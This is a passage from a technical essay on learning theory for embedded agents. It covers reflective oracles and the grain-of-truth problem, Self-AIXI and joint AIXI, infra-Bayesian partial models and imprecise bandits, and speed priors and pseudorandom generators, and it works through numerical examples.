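and the player asks whether this exceeds a half. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.4, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer yes and the player chooses heads. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly a half, so the oracle may randomise and the player randomises with it. The player gains nothing by being unpredictable in that round, but its randomness is what allows both players' beliefs about each other to be correct.

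The class of all strategies that a program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle contains every computable strategy, a mixture of all its own members, and a best response to that mixture. This solves the grain-of-truth problem. Solomonoff's class also contains a mixture of its members, but AIXI's actions fall outside it.

Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three people who wrote the 2016 paper, say that the earlier work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They explicitly construct the required mixture and show that Bayesian players who use it satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions without any added exploration. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about anything beyond the next round end up randomising at close to 50–50.

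The impossibility theorems still hold, but the new class doesn't meet their assumptions because it lacks Nachbar's third property. To show this, the paper lists all programs and defines a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for program t's next move and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it makes a move that the new strategy would never make.

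Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs drawn from a continuum, whereas a player in the new class can consider only countably many games. That difference alone may not answer the argument, since exact ties could still be rare among countably many games. Wyeth and colleagues therefore add that the oracle determines how to complete the programs that never return anything. These programs have some weight in every player's mixture, so the oracle can adjust them by just enough to make two moves exactly equal in value. This is a valid answer, but it requires a remarkable amount of the oracle, which has to settle countless otherwise arbitrary details so that every player's beliefs fit every other player's.

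### When the game is unknown too

Players whose priors contain a grain of truth can still play badly forever if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players of matching pennies who don't know the rules or even that they have an opponent. The matcher repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing strategy, the matcher by always playing heads and the mismatcher by repeating tails, tails, heads. But neither ever changes, because each has a dogmatic prior under which leaving its present strategy risks a reward of 0 forever.

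If the players use Thompson sampling instead, they explore enough to overcome such priors. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response then tends to one, even if the game never repeats. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to players with different sets of possible moves.

This equilibrium is weaker than the result might suggest. The players may have false beliefs about situations that never arise, because they get no evidence to correct them. As with BayesExp, players are also judged only on what they can still achieve, so two players who have ruined each other's prospects while exploring can meet the standard.

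### One oracle for everyone

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the research programme described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, objects to the requirement that all the agents share one oracle. This requirement is much stronger than it sounds, because many different reflective oracles exist.

Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each wants to pass on the same side as the other. Each driver's program queries an oracle about whether the other driver is more likely than not to choose left, then goes left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent, since both drivers then go left, and so is one that always answers no, since both then go right. The drivers pass safely if they share either of these oracles, but they collide if they use different ones, even though both oracles are consistent.

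The drivers could learn from repeated near misses, because "always go left" is computable and so belongs to both drivers' classes. In general, though, one agent's oracle may give answers that no program using the other agent's oracle can reproduce. The first agent's behaviour can then lie outside the second agent's class, in which case the grain of truth condition fails.

Sharing an oracle therefore gives agents a common convention as well as extra computing power. Wyeth and colleagues observe that for any probability measure, some reflective oracle lets programs compute it. So the choice of oracle, like the choice of universal machine, can add any amount of information to a prior that is supposed to contain none.

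They concede that assuming all players use the same oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of one mind. The assumption seems easiest to defend for a single agent that predicts itself, since it can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the world and does not model what produces them. That is a mistake for Emmy, because the same physical laws govern her body and the things she observes. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an alternative, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one universal mixture for its environment and another for its own behaviour. For each possible action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it took that action now and then behaved as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate.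 Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the way people make plans without knowing whether they will stick to them.

The original argument that Self-AIXI eventually acts like AIXI assumed that the agent's hypothesis class contained its own policy, without giving a class for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues supply one using a reflective oracle. They say the argument also requires the agent to be "reasonable off-policy", and that nobody has shown this to hold for any class.

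A lock shows why beliefs about actions never taken matter here. Suppose that pressing the left button always pays 0.1, and that pressing the right button pays nothing the first time and 1 if the agent presses it again immediately. The agent knows all this. But its universal machine favours programs that nearly always press left, even just after a right press, so it expects to press right next time with a probability of only 5%. Over two steps, the expected rewards are

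left now: 0.1 + 0.95 · 0.1 = 0.195

right now: 0 + 0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.1 = 0.145

So the agent presses left, which confirms its beliefs about itself, and it keeps pressing left forever. If it ever pressed right, it would see that a second press was worth 1 and would certainly make it. Its 5% estimate is therefore badly wrong, but it never finds out because it never presses right. AIXI plans both steps together, so it would press right twice and earn 1. Self-AIXI has no false beliefs about the lock, but a bad choice of machine has misled it about its own behavior.

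### One mixture for actions and observations

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way to make AIXI part of its world. Their "joint AIXI" applies a single universal mixture to the whole history, including actions, as if one program had generated everything. It then chooses actions based on the observations and rewards the mixture predicts will follow.

This changes what the agent can infer from its own actions. Suppose it has two equally likely hypotheses. In the good world, it always receives a reward of 1 and has a 90% chance of pressing a button. In the bad world, it always receives 0 and has a 10% chance of pressing it. The button has no effect in either world. AIXI gives both actions an expected reward of 0.5. For joint AIXI, pressing the button is evidence that the world is good, so pressing has an expected reward of 0.9 and not pressing has 0.1. Philosophers call this way of choosing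 evidential decision theory, because it rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it.

Joint AIXI's actions, like AIXI's, come from outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore ask whether the mixture still learns how the world responds in the worst case, where an adversary picks the actions. They test this in a very simple world, in which each observation is a copy of the agent's last action.

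An earlier theorem about selected bits covers this case. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) asked whether Solomonoff's mixture can learn a pattern in part of a sequence when the rest has no pattern. In 00 11 00 00 11 …, for example, the odd bits can be anything, but each even bit repeats the one before it and so is easy for a person to predict. The question matters for a program that learns to recognise letters, because a simple rule may connect each image to its label even if no computable rule generates the images.

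The answer depends on whether Solomonoff's mixture is normalised, which rarely matters elsewhere. The mixture is a semimeasure, so it reserves some probability for the sequence stopping. Suppose it gives the correct next bit 60%, the wrong bit 2% and stopping 38%. Normalising removes the possibility of stopping and rescales the other two, so the correct bit gets 0.60/0.62, or about 97%. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised mixture eventually predicts any computable pattern of this kind with a probability approaching 100%. They also prove that the original mixture can fail even on repeated bits. On some sequence, necessarily an uncomputable one, its probability for the repeated bit falls short of 100% by a fixed amount infinitely often. Since the normalised version succeeds on the same sequence, the missing probability must be going to the sequence stopping rather than to the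 wrong bit.

For joint AIXI, this means an adversary can choose actions for which the unnormalised mixture never properly learns that observations copy actions, and its total log loss on the observations grows without limit. AIXI's own mixture, which takes the actions as given, loses only a fixed number of bits in the copying world, whatever the actions. When Wyeth and Hutter normalise joint AIXI's mixture, it learns to predict every deterministic computable environment.

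The failure may never affect joint AIXI in practice, because joint AIXI chooses its own actions rather than having an adversary choose them. Nobody has shown whether it would ever produce the damaging sequences. The positive result covers only predictions along the history that actually occurs. It doesn't cover worlds that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to them.

The earlier proof of the theorem on selected bits relied on a result that four other mathematicians had communicated privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a published version. They give a new proof that also shows how fast the normalised mixture learns. For a pattern with a program of k bits, their bound on the total squared error is a constant times k⁴ · 4^k. For k = 100, that is about 10⁶⁸ before the constant,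 compared with about 35 in Solomonoff's theorem when the whole sequence comes from a 100-bit program. They don't know whether the true figure is that large. For simple classification, in which each label depends only on the item before it and the program runs within a fixed time limit, they prove a far smaller bound of about k³ times a power of log k.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also suspect that only some unnormalised universal mixtures fail on repeated bits. If so, the failure is partly another effect of the choice of machine.

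### Universes with similar agents in them

Meulemans and colleagues combine self-prediction with reflective oracles. Their hypotheses are "universes", each describing how an agent and its surroundings develop together, including the agent's learning and any other agents. The class includes all computable universes, with more weight on simpler ones, and a reflective oracle ensures that it also includes universes containing agents of the same kind. The agents therefore have a grain of truth about one another and themselves, and their predictions converge to the true probabilities.

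A prior over universes connects an agent's beliefs about itself with its beliefs about others. Suppose Emmy's program is 1,000 bits long and she meets another agent. If her prior treated the two programs as independent, the chance that the other agent had exactly her program would be about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But a description of a universe with two copies of her program can give the program once and use perhaps ten more bits to specify that it appears twice. Under a prior over whole universes, the chance is therefore about one in a thousand. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

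This can make cooperation rational for an agent that reasons evidentially. Suppose the players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Let s be the probability that the other player will do the same as Emmy. Her expected payoff is 3s if she cooperates and 5 − 4s if she defects, so she should cooperate if s is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the other player is an exact copy of her, s is 1. Under standard game theory she should still defect, because her choice does not cause the copy's choice.

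Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in repeated interactions, their agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. The theorem does not guarantee that they reach an embedded equilibrium, which the paper defines as one where agents respond to the similarities that really exist.

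The difference can be large if the universal machine is badly chosen. Suppose two identical agents use a machine that has short programs for universes where both agents defect, and where the other would still defect if one of them cooperated. Each agent expects to earn 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so both defect. In fact, if one had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated too. But what they observe fits the false universes and the true one equally well, so the odds between them never change. The agents have a grain of truth and predict every move correctly, but they earn 1 in every round when they could have earned 3.

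## Priors over partial descriptions of the world

A reflective oracle would let Emmy's hypotheses include agents like herself, but no such device exists, and each hypothesis would still have to describe everything she might observe. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider the grain-of-truth problem still open and work on a different response, letting hypotheses be incomplete. A partial model constrains some features of the world and leaves the rest open. For example, Emmy may know that a shop opens at nine without knowing what its customers will talk about. The model is true as long as its constraint holds, so a small mind can have a true hypothesis about a very large world. But a partial model doesn't give a single expected reward for each action, so Emmy needs a new rule for choosing actions.

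### Judging an action by its worst case

The usual approach represents a partial model as the set of all probability distributions that satisfy its constraint. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set. It must be closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex, which means that if two distributions belong to it, so does any weighted average of them. The maximin rule then rates each action by its lowest expected reward over the set and picks the action with the highest rating:

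value of action a = min over P in the set of E_P[reward of a]

A bandit problem is a standard model of repeated choice, named after slot machines, in which each option is called an arm. Suppose arm A pays 0.5 on average and arm B pays between 0.4 and 0.9. An agent using the maximin rule rates B by its lowest possible value, 0.4, and chooses A. An agent that treats all values in that range as equally likely rates B at 0.65 and chooses B. Now suppose both agents learn that B pays at least 0.6.

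| What the agent knows about B | Worst case | Average | Maximin chooses | Averaging chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| between 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | A | B |
| between 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | B | B |

The news changes the maximin agent's choice and raises its guaranteed reward from 0.5 to 0.6. The averaging agent was already choosing B but had no guarantee above 0.4.

People often behave like the maximin agent. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or black. No single probability can explain this, because they would have to give red and black each less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to one.

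Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which principles lead to maximin. They kept most of the standard axioms of rational choice, such as that preferences are complete and transitive, and that a bet is at least as good as another if it pays at least as much in every case. They weakened the independence axiom, which says that if you prefer one bet to another, you should still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third bet. Their version requires this only when the third bet pays a fixed amount. They also added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if two bets are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either. For example, in Ellsberg's second urn, a bet on red and a bet on black each have no chance of winning in the worst case, but letting a fair coin pick the colour wins half the time whatever the urn contains.

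An agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if it applied maximin to some credal set. The axioms don't determine which set, just as the standard axioms don't determine which prior.

### Why averaging brings back the old problem

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning based on credal sets. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set instead. Kosoy answered that any average is an ordinary Bayesian prior, so its guarantees apply only to worlds that match something in that prior. With a credal set, the guarantee holds if the true world is anywhere in the set.

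Matching pennies shows how using a credal set differs from using a single prior. Suppose Emmy is the matcher and knows nothing about her opponent. If she averages over every possible bias, she predicts with Laplace's rule, and an opponent who knows her program can win every round. If she instead puts every possible strategy into a credal set, any predictable plan, such as always playing heads, wins no rounds in the worst case. Tossing a fair coin in private wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so it is the maximin choice.

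Averaging can also spoil beliefs about things the agent could have learned. Kosoy's example is a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a rule while the odd-numbered bits are a mystery. Suppose 80% of the even bits are 1s, and the odd bits come from some complicated process that produces 90% 1s. A Bayesian has two complete hypotheses:

- The first gives even bits an 80% chance of being 1 and treats odd bits as fair coin tosses.
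- The second treats even bits as fair coin tosses and gives odd bits an 80% chance of being 1.

Each even bit favours the first hypothesis by 0.278 bits of log loss on average, but each odd bit favours the second by 0.478. After 100 bits of each kind, the typical odds are about a million to one in favour of the second hypothesis, so the agent is nearly certain of a falsehood about the even bits. This would not have happened if both hypotheses had made the same predictions about the odd bits, because those bits would not have affected the odds. Partial models of the even bits avoid the problem because they make no predictions about the odd bits.

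### Updating a set without abandoning a plan

The natural way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. But an agent that does this may make a plan and then abandon it, even when everything has happened as it expected.

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells Emmy whether it is yellow. If it is, she gets $1. If not, she must bet on red or black, and she gets $1 if she is right.

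Before the draw, she compares two plans. If she plans to bet on black, she wins with any black or yellow ball, so her chance is exactly 2/3. If she plans to bet on red, she wins with a red or yellow ball, and her chance could be as low as 1/3 because there may be no yellow balls. She therefore plans to bet on black.

Then she hears that the ball is not yellow. If the urn had no yellow balls, red now has probability 1/3 and black 2/3. If it had no black balls, red has probability 1 and black 0. The worst-case probability is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so she bets on red. She could have predicted this and would have paid to prevent it. Theorists call such an agent dynamically inconsistent.

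Her original plan was safe because a shortage of black balls would have meant more yellow ones, which also paid. The naive update discards the yellow balls and with them the reason for the plan. Kosoy and Appel's rule keeps a record of this reason. In place of each distribution, the agent stores a pair (m, b). Here m is what remains of the distribution after the agent removes the cases it has ruled out, without rescaling to one, and b is the expected reward from the removed cases. The value of a bet f is then

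min over pairs (m, b) of [Σₓ m(x) · f(x) + b]

Let y be the probability of yellow, which may be anything from 0 to 2/3. After the news, m gives 1/3 to red and 2/3 − y to black, and b is y, because yellow would have paid $1. The two bets are worth

black: (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3

red: 1/3 + y, which is at least 1/3

So she bets on black, as planned. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of these (m, b) pairs, adjusted so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. An ordinary credal set is the special case where every b is zero and every m adds up to one. In the interview, Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule in a different mathematical form. She counts the new form and its combination with reinforcement learning among her and Appel's contributions.

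Consistency has the strange consequence that Emmy's best bet depends on what she would have received in a case she knows did not occur. If yellow had paid nothing, b would be zero and she should bet on red. Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian has to keep track of such cases, which uses more of a limited memory.

### Learning by betting

Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) proves a convergence theorem for partial models, which it calls incomplete models. The forecaster starts with a countable list of these models, each a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences. If the true distribution belongs to one of these sets, the forecasts converge to that set, but not necessarily to the true distribution, because the model leaves some features unspecified.

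The proof treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each partial model has gamblers who make only bets that are profitable if the model is true. Suppose the gambler for the model "every even bit repeats the bit before it" starts with a 2⁻²⁰ share of all the money in the market. It skips the odd bits and bets everything it has that each even bit will be a repeat. If the model is true, then whenever the forecaster gives the repeated bit a probability of 60% or less, a ticket that pays $1 costs at most 60 cents, and the gambler's money grows by a factor of at least 5/3. After 28 such bets, the gambler would have more than all the money in the market. The forecaster sets its prices so that the gamblers as a group never gain, so it can give the repeated bit such a low probability at most 27 times, whatever the odd bits are.

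Starting money serves as prior weight here, and the argument closely resembles the one for the regret bound. The result is weaker than its Bayesian counterpart in one respect. Once a Bayesian has learned a true model, its forecasts are reliable even for the arbitrarily distant future, but the theorem for partial models doesn't guarantee this.

### Learning which guarantee holds

An agent that acts must find out which of its partial models is true, and the world may choose freely among the distributions that the true model allows. Theorists imagine an adversary making these choices. Regret then compares the agent with someone who knows the true model but not the adversary's choices:

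regret = N · (maximin value of the true model) − expected total reward over N rounds

The two-armed example shows how an agent can keep this regret low. Suppose each payment lies between 0 and 1, and the agent considers a strong model, in which B's expected payment is always at least 0.6, and a weak model, in which B's expected payment can be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. The agent starts by acting on the strong model and playing B. It gives up on that model and switches to A permanently if its total reward after n rounds is more than √(7n) below 0.6n.

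If the strong model is true, the chance that bad luck makes the agent give up within 1,000 rounds is less than 0.1%. If only the weak model is true, the adversary can lower B's payments at any time, but until the agent switches, it trails a player who always chose A by at most √(7n) − 0.1n, which is never more than 17.5. Including the final round, the agent loses at most 18 units of reward. The agent learns only whether acting on the strong model's guarantee has become a mistake, not what B will pay.

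This agent is optimistic about which model is true and pessimistic about everything the model does not specify. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) uses the same combination in a problem with infinitely many arms. Its algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data and finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It plays that model's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to rule out part of the set, then repeats the process.

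In one of her examples, a town's residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes at traffic lights. The model assumes that the expected total number of leisure trips and the expected traffic on the third road are fixed but unknown. It doesn't specify how the residents divide between the beach and the cinema, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. Each arm is a setting of the lights, and the reward is higher when drivers wait less.

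Drivers wait an average of r²/(2(r + g)) seconds, by Kosoy's formula, at a light that is red for r seconds and green for g seconds. With a 60-second cycle, they wait an average of 3.3 seconds on the beach road if its light is red for 20 seconds, and 13.3 seconds on the cinema road if its light is red for 40. The worst case is then that every leisure driver goes to the cinema. If both lights are red for 30 seconds, leisure drivers wait an average of 7.5 seconds wherever they go.

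Kosoy proves that her algorithm's regret grows roughly as √N, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof makes four assumptions:

- Each model constrains only the average outcome of an arm, although that outcome can include more than the reward.
- The constraints are equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 1,000", and not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and does not change too steeply with it.
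- A finite list of numbers describes each model, and these numbers enter the equations linearly.

The second assumption excludes the model "B pays at least 0.6". Kosoy mentions that models stated as inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. The two-armed example does not have this problem because it has so few arms.

The bound also depends on the angle at which a model's equations cut through the space of possible outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a model restricts the average outcome to a line. A line that just touches the edge allows only one point. If the line moves inwards by 0.01, it allows points up to 0.14 from the original point in either direction. A tiny error in the constraint can therefore cause a much larger error in the estimated worst case. According to Kosoy, her thesis shows that this dependence is unavoidable.

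### A more general guarantee

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the approach to a much wider range of problems, in which the adversary can change its behaviour over time and react to everything the agent has done. Its example is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move, but not how people behave, since people may respond to what the robot did earlier.

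Their method first estimates what each action will lead to, using another betting market, and then chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help distinguish the models. The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1, between the estimate and the nearest distribution consistent with a true model. With a million partial models and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the total error is at most about 19, however many rounds the agent plays. This is close to what a Bayesian achieves with complete models.

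Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic gambler to the market, which profits whenever the market's reward prediction is too high. Ordinary Bayesian learning has no counterpart to this gambler, but the market needs it. Suppose a true model guarantees that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, the actual reward is 0.8, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the model, so the model's gambler has no reason to bet against it. Without the pessimistic gambler, the agent would overestimate its reward forever.

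The method also covers a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent moves between states and the adversary influences each move. If an episode lasts H steps and there are S states and A actions, regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Each episode starts from the same state, so a mistake can ruin at most one episode. Emmy never restarts, so she could still fall into a trap and never recover. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats reinforcement learning without realizability as a largely unsolved problem, although theorists understand the corresponding problems in pure prediction well.

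### What pessimism costs

An agent can have zero regret in this sense and still do very poorly. Suppose arm B gives a reward of 0.9 in every round, but the agent's only true model is that B gives between 0.4 and 0.9. The agent chooses A and gets 0.5 forever. Its regret is zero because 0.5 is the best reward it can guarantee under this model. Kosoy accepts a weaker standard of success in order to assume less about the world.

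A richer list of models reduces the reward the agent loses through pessimism. If the list also contains the model "B pays at least 0.85", that model is true as well. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against every model on its list will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. The agent is therefore pessimistic only about what its best true model leaves open. A model that leaves everything open is true in every world, but it doesn't help the agent choose an action because every action has the same worst case.

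A longer list leaves more to learn. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines each month. Each model uses ten numbers to describe how two of the symptoms respond and leaves a third symptom unspecified. With her figures, the main term of the regret bound is about 4,600 · √N, before logarithmic factors and constants. If a month's reward can vary by at most 2, the regret over N months cannot exceed 2N, so the bound provides no information for the first five million months. Appel and Kosoy's version reduces the contribution of the ten numbers from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10, but the bound is still too large to be useful for a human patient. Both results are upper bounds, and the algorithms may learn much faster in practice.

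### The prior that remains

Partial models weaken the realizability assumption but don't remove it, because at least one useful model on the list has to be true. The traffic model fixes the total number of leisure trips but not how they divide between beach and cinema, so it fails if the total doubles in the holidays. Someone had to know that the total was stable and the division was not. An observer who instead fixed the number of beach trips and left the total open would have had a false model. The choice of what to constrain therefore brings in knowledge about the world, just as the choice of description language does for a Solomonoff prior.

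The agent also needs weights for its partial models. In a betting market, these weights are the gamblers' starting funds. If models with shorter descriptions get more money, the weights again depend on the choice of universal machine.

For a forecaster, a poor choice of weights only delays learning. An infra-Bayesian agent that acts on its weights could have a more serious problem. Suppose it puts 30% on the model in which B pays at least 0.6 and 70% on the one in which B may pay as little as 0.4. It rates B by averaging the two worst cases:

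0.3 · 0.6 + 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.46

If it looks only one round ahead, it will choose A every time and never test B, much like the agent with the dogmatic prior. Kosoy's bandit algorithm avoids this because it doesn't weight its models at all. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, a short post about her thesis, she says she called the work "imprecise" and not "infra-Bayesian" because its guarantee covers the worst case over all the models and is not Bayesian in any interesting sense. She adds that she has not extended the result from credal sets to general infradistributions, which the consistent update rule needs. So the theory has a consistent way to update and an algorithm with a strong guarantee, but that guarantee does not apply to an agent that simply updates its weights and maximises.

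### Whether a bounded agent could use it

A partial model takes less memory than a complete one, but finding the best action under it may take more computation, because the agent has to search for the worst case of every action. In the same post, Kosoy suspected that nobody had found an efficient algorithm for her bandit problem mainly because nobody had got around to it. She was partly right. Two years after the thesis, Kosoy and Pathak gave an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and whose regret still grows roughly as √T over T rounds. (They report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved their original bound of T^(2/3) to √T, and that they drafted the appendix proofs with AI models.)

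Their algorithm plays one arm repeatedly, averages the outcomes, and widens its estimate of what can happen only when the average falls clearly outside that estimate. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the agent never learns that this freedom exists, but it loses nothing as a result. In the traffic example, residents might always divide evenly between the beach and the cinema. The agent couldn't tell whether they had to do this or just happened to, and it wouldn't need to know unless their behavior changed.

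However, the algorithm works only when the possible arms and the possible outcomes both form balls, as in ordinary geometry, and the reward is linear. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small changes make the problem NP-hard, so almost no computer scientist expects a fast algorithm for it. One change is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list of results. This is probably the most natural case, and it includes the doctor's problem. In most of these variants, finding the best action is hard even when the agent knows the true model. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which learning is hard even though planning is easy.

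### Aiming for the closest hypothesis instead

When the true hypothesis may be missing, learning theorists more often use agnostic learning. An agnostic learner assumes nothing about the world and tries to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in a given class, even if all of them are wrong. This works well for many prediction problems, because each observation tests all the hypotheses at once. But an agent that acts usually sees only the results of the policy it followed. If trying one policy reveals nothing about the others, the agent may have to try them one by one, like someone guessing a password.

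Kosoy and Pathak note that regret in agnostic bandit problems grows with the square root of the number of policies, and that no guarantee is possible for some infinite classes of policies. They describe agnostic reinforcement learning as usually intractable, even with unlimited computing power, because it would need too much data. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of adversarial problems in which regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. This lower bound does not apply to regret against the maximin value, which is an easier target.

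Another approach accepts a lasting loss proportional to the distance between the world and the agent's nearest model. Appel and Kosoy object that guarantees of this kind typically require the model to be a good approximation everywhere, while realistic approximations tend to fail outside some region. For example, treating the ground as flat works for laying out a garden but not for crossing an ocean. A partial model can describe the Earth's surface as flat within a garden without specifying its shape over an ocean.

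With only two arms, the agnostic approach is clearly better. An agnostic learner would soon discover that B was giving a reward of 0.9 and would get nearly that much, while the maximin agent with the vague model stayed at 0.5. But Emmy has far more policies than she could ever try, and she can learn something about many of them at once from a true partial model.

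## What limited computation takes away

A partial model, like any hypothesis in a universal prior, helps Emmy only if she can work out what it implies before she has to act. Putnam's argument put no limit on her time, and she loses much more if she has to predict each observation before it arrives. The obvious response is to build the time limit into the prior by giving less weight to hypotheses that are slow to run.

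### Charging hypotheses for time

Levin proposed a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts running time as well as length. If a program p prints x in t steps, its cost is

ℓ(p) + log₂ t

and Kt(x) is the lowest cost of any program that prints x. One more bit of program costs as much as doubling the running time. A 100-bit program that takes a billion steps costs about 130, so a 115-bit program that takes a thousand steps beats it with a cost of about 125.

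Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a prior in 2002 and called it the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, added a simpler variant and were the first to prove how well such priors predict. Up to a constant factor, a program that prints the data in t steps contributes

Schmidhuber's prior: 2^(−2ℓ(p)) / t

the variant: 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t

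Schmidhuber's version penalizes length twice because it runs all programs in phases. Extra length lowers a program's weight directly and also makes the program finish in a later phase, which counts for less.

The usual domination argument still works. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in n² steps. The variant gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−1000)/n², so its total log loss is at most

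1000 + 2 log₂ n

After a million bits this is 1,040, only 40 more than the bound for Solomonoff's mixture. For data that involve chance, Filan and colleagues assign each prediction a loss between 0 and 1 and compare the variant with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. If a fast program can estimate those probabilities, the variant's extra loss over n predictions grows no faster than √(n log n). They suspect that Schmidhuber's prior has no such guarantee, because its double penalty also applies to random bits.

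Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but the known methods take time that grows exponentially with the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponentially for the variant. Filan and colleagues also prove that no program can closely approximate either prior in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length, such as n³.

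Their proof follows Putnam's. If a polynomial-time program could approximate the variant, the sequence built to defeat the variant would also be computable in polynomial time. The variant would have to predict that sequence with few mistakes, yet it would get every bit wrong. Like Solomonoff's mixture, a speed prior predicts every sequence in some computational class, so it cannot itself be computed within that class's limits.

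Schmidhuber's prior takes only polynomial time on a sequence that a polynomial-time program prints, but the constant factor is too large for Emmy. His procedure doesn't start on 100-bit programs until phase 100, after it has run shorter programs for about 1.2 × 10³² steps. A machine that runs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about four million years to get that far.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk instead set limits in advance on the length and running time of the hypotheses, and obtained a polynomial-time predictor that learns every source within those limits. The predictor fails on some sources that need a higher time limit, so whoever sets the limits has to know roughly how complicated the world is.

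### A short seed that defeats fast predictors

A speed prior gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to run, but it doesn't account for the time Emmy needs to find the right one. Finding it can take far longer than running it, and cryptography depends on this difference.

A function f is one-way if it is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is fast, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. More exactly, if x is random, any polynomial-time method given only f(x) has a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (a proof would also settle whether P equals NP), but modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

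A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a much longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby showed how to build one from any one-way function. Andrew Yao had shown in 1982 that a generator's output passes every such test exactly when no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

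Suppose someone tosses coins to choose a 256-bit seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it to a million bits, which Emmy sees one at a time. She knows the generator but not the seed. A predictor with unlimited time can run the generator on all 2²⁵⁶ seeds (about 10⁷⁷) and eliminate those that disagree with the data. Each bit eliminates about half of the remaining seeds. Soon after the 256th bit, only the true seed is likely to be left, and the predictor then predicts every later bit correctly. Its total log loss is about 256 bits, plus a constant for the length of the generator's program if it has to learn the generator too.

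A bounded predictor cannot search that many seeds, and if the generator is secure, there is no short cut. It loses about one bit on every prediction and about a million bits in total. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove that on n bits of a generator's output, the best polynomial-time model has an expected loss of more than n − 2 bits, minus a negligible correction. (The theorem is about seeds of growing length, so the 256-bit seed is only an illustration.)

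Putnam's sequence defeats the one predictor that somebody built it for. Whoever runs a pseudorandom generator doesn't need to know anything about the predictor.

The example also shows that realizability is not enough. Each of Emmy's 2²⁵⁶ hypotheses runs fast, and one of them is true. The variant of the speed prior would learn the sequence. If the generator takes a billion steps and its program is c bits long, the variant loses at most about 256 + c + 30 bits. But Emmy can't compute that prior, and if the generator is secure, no other method she has time for will do as well.

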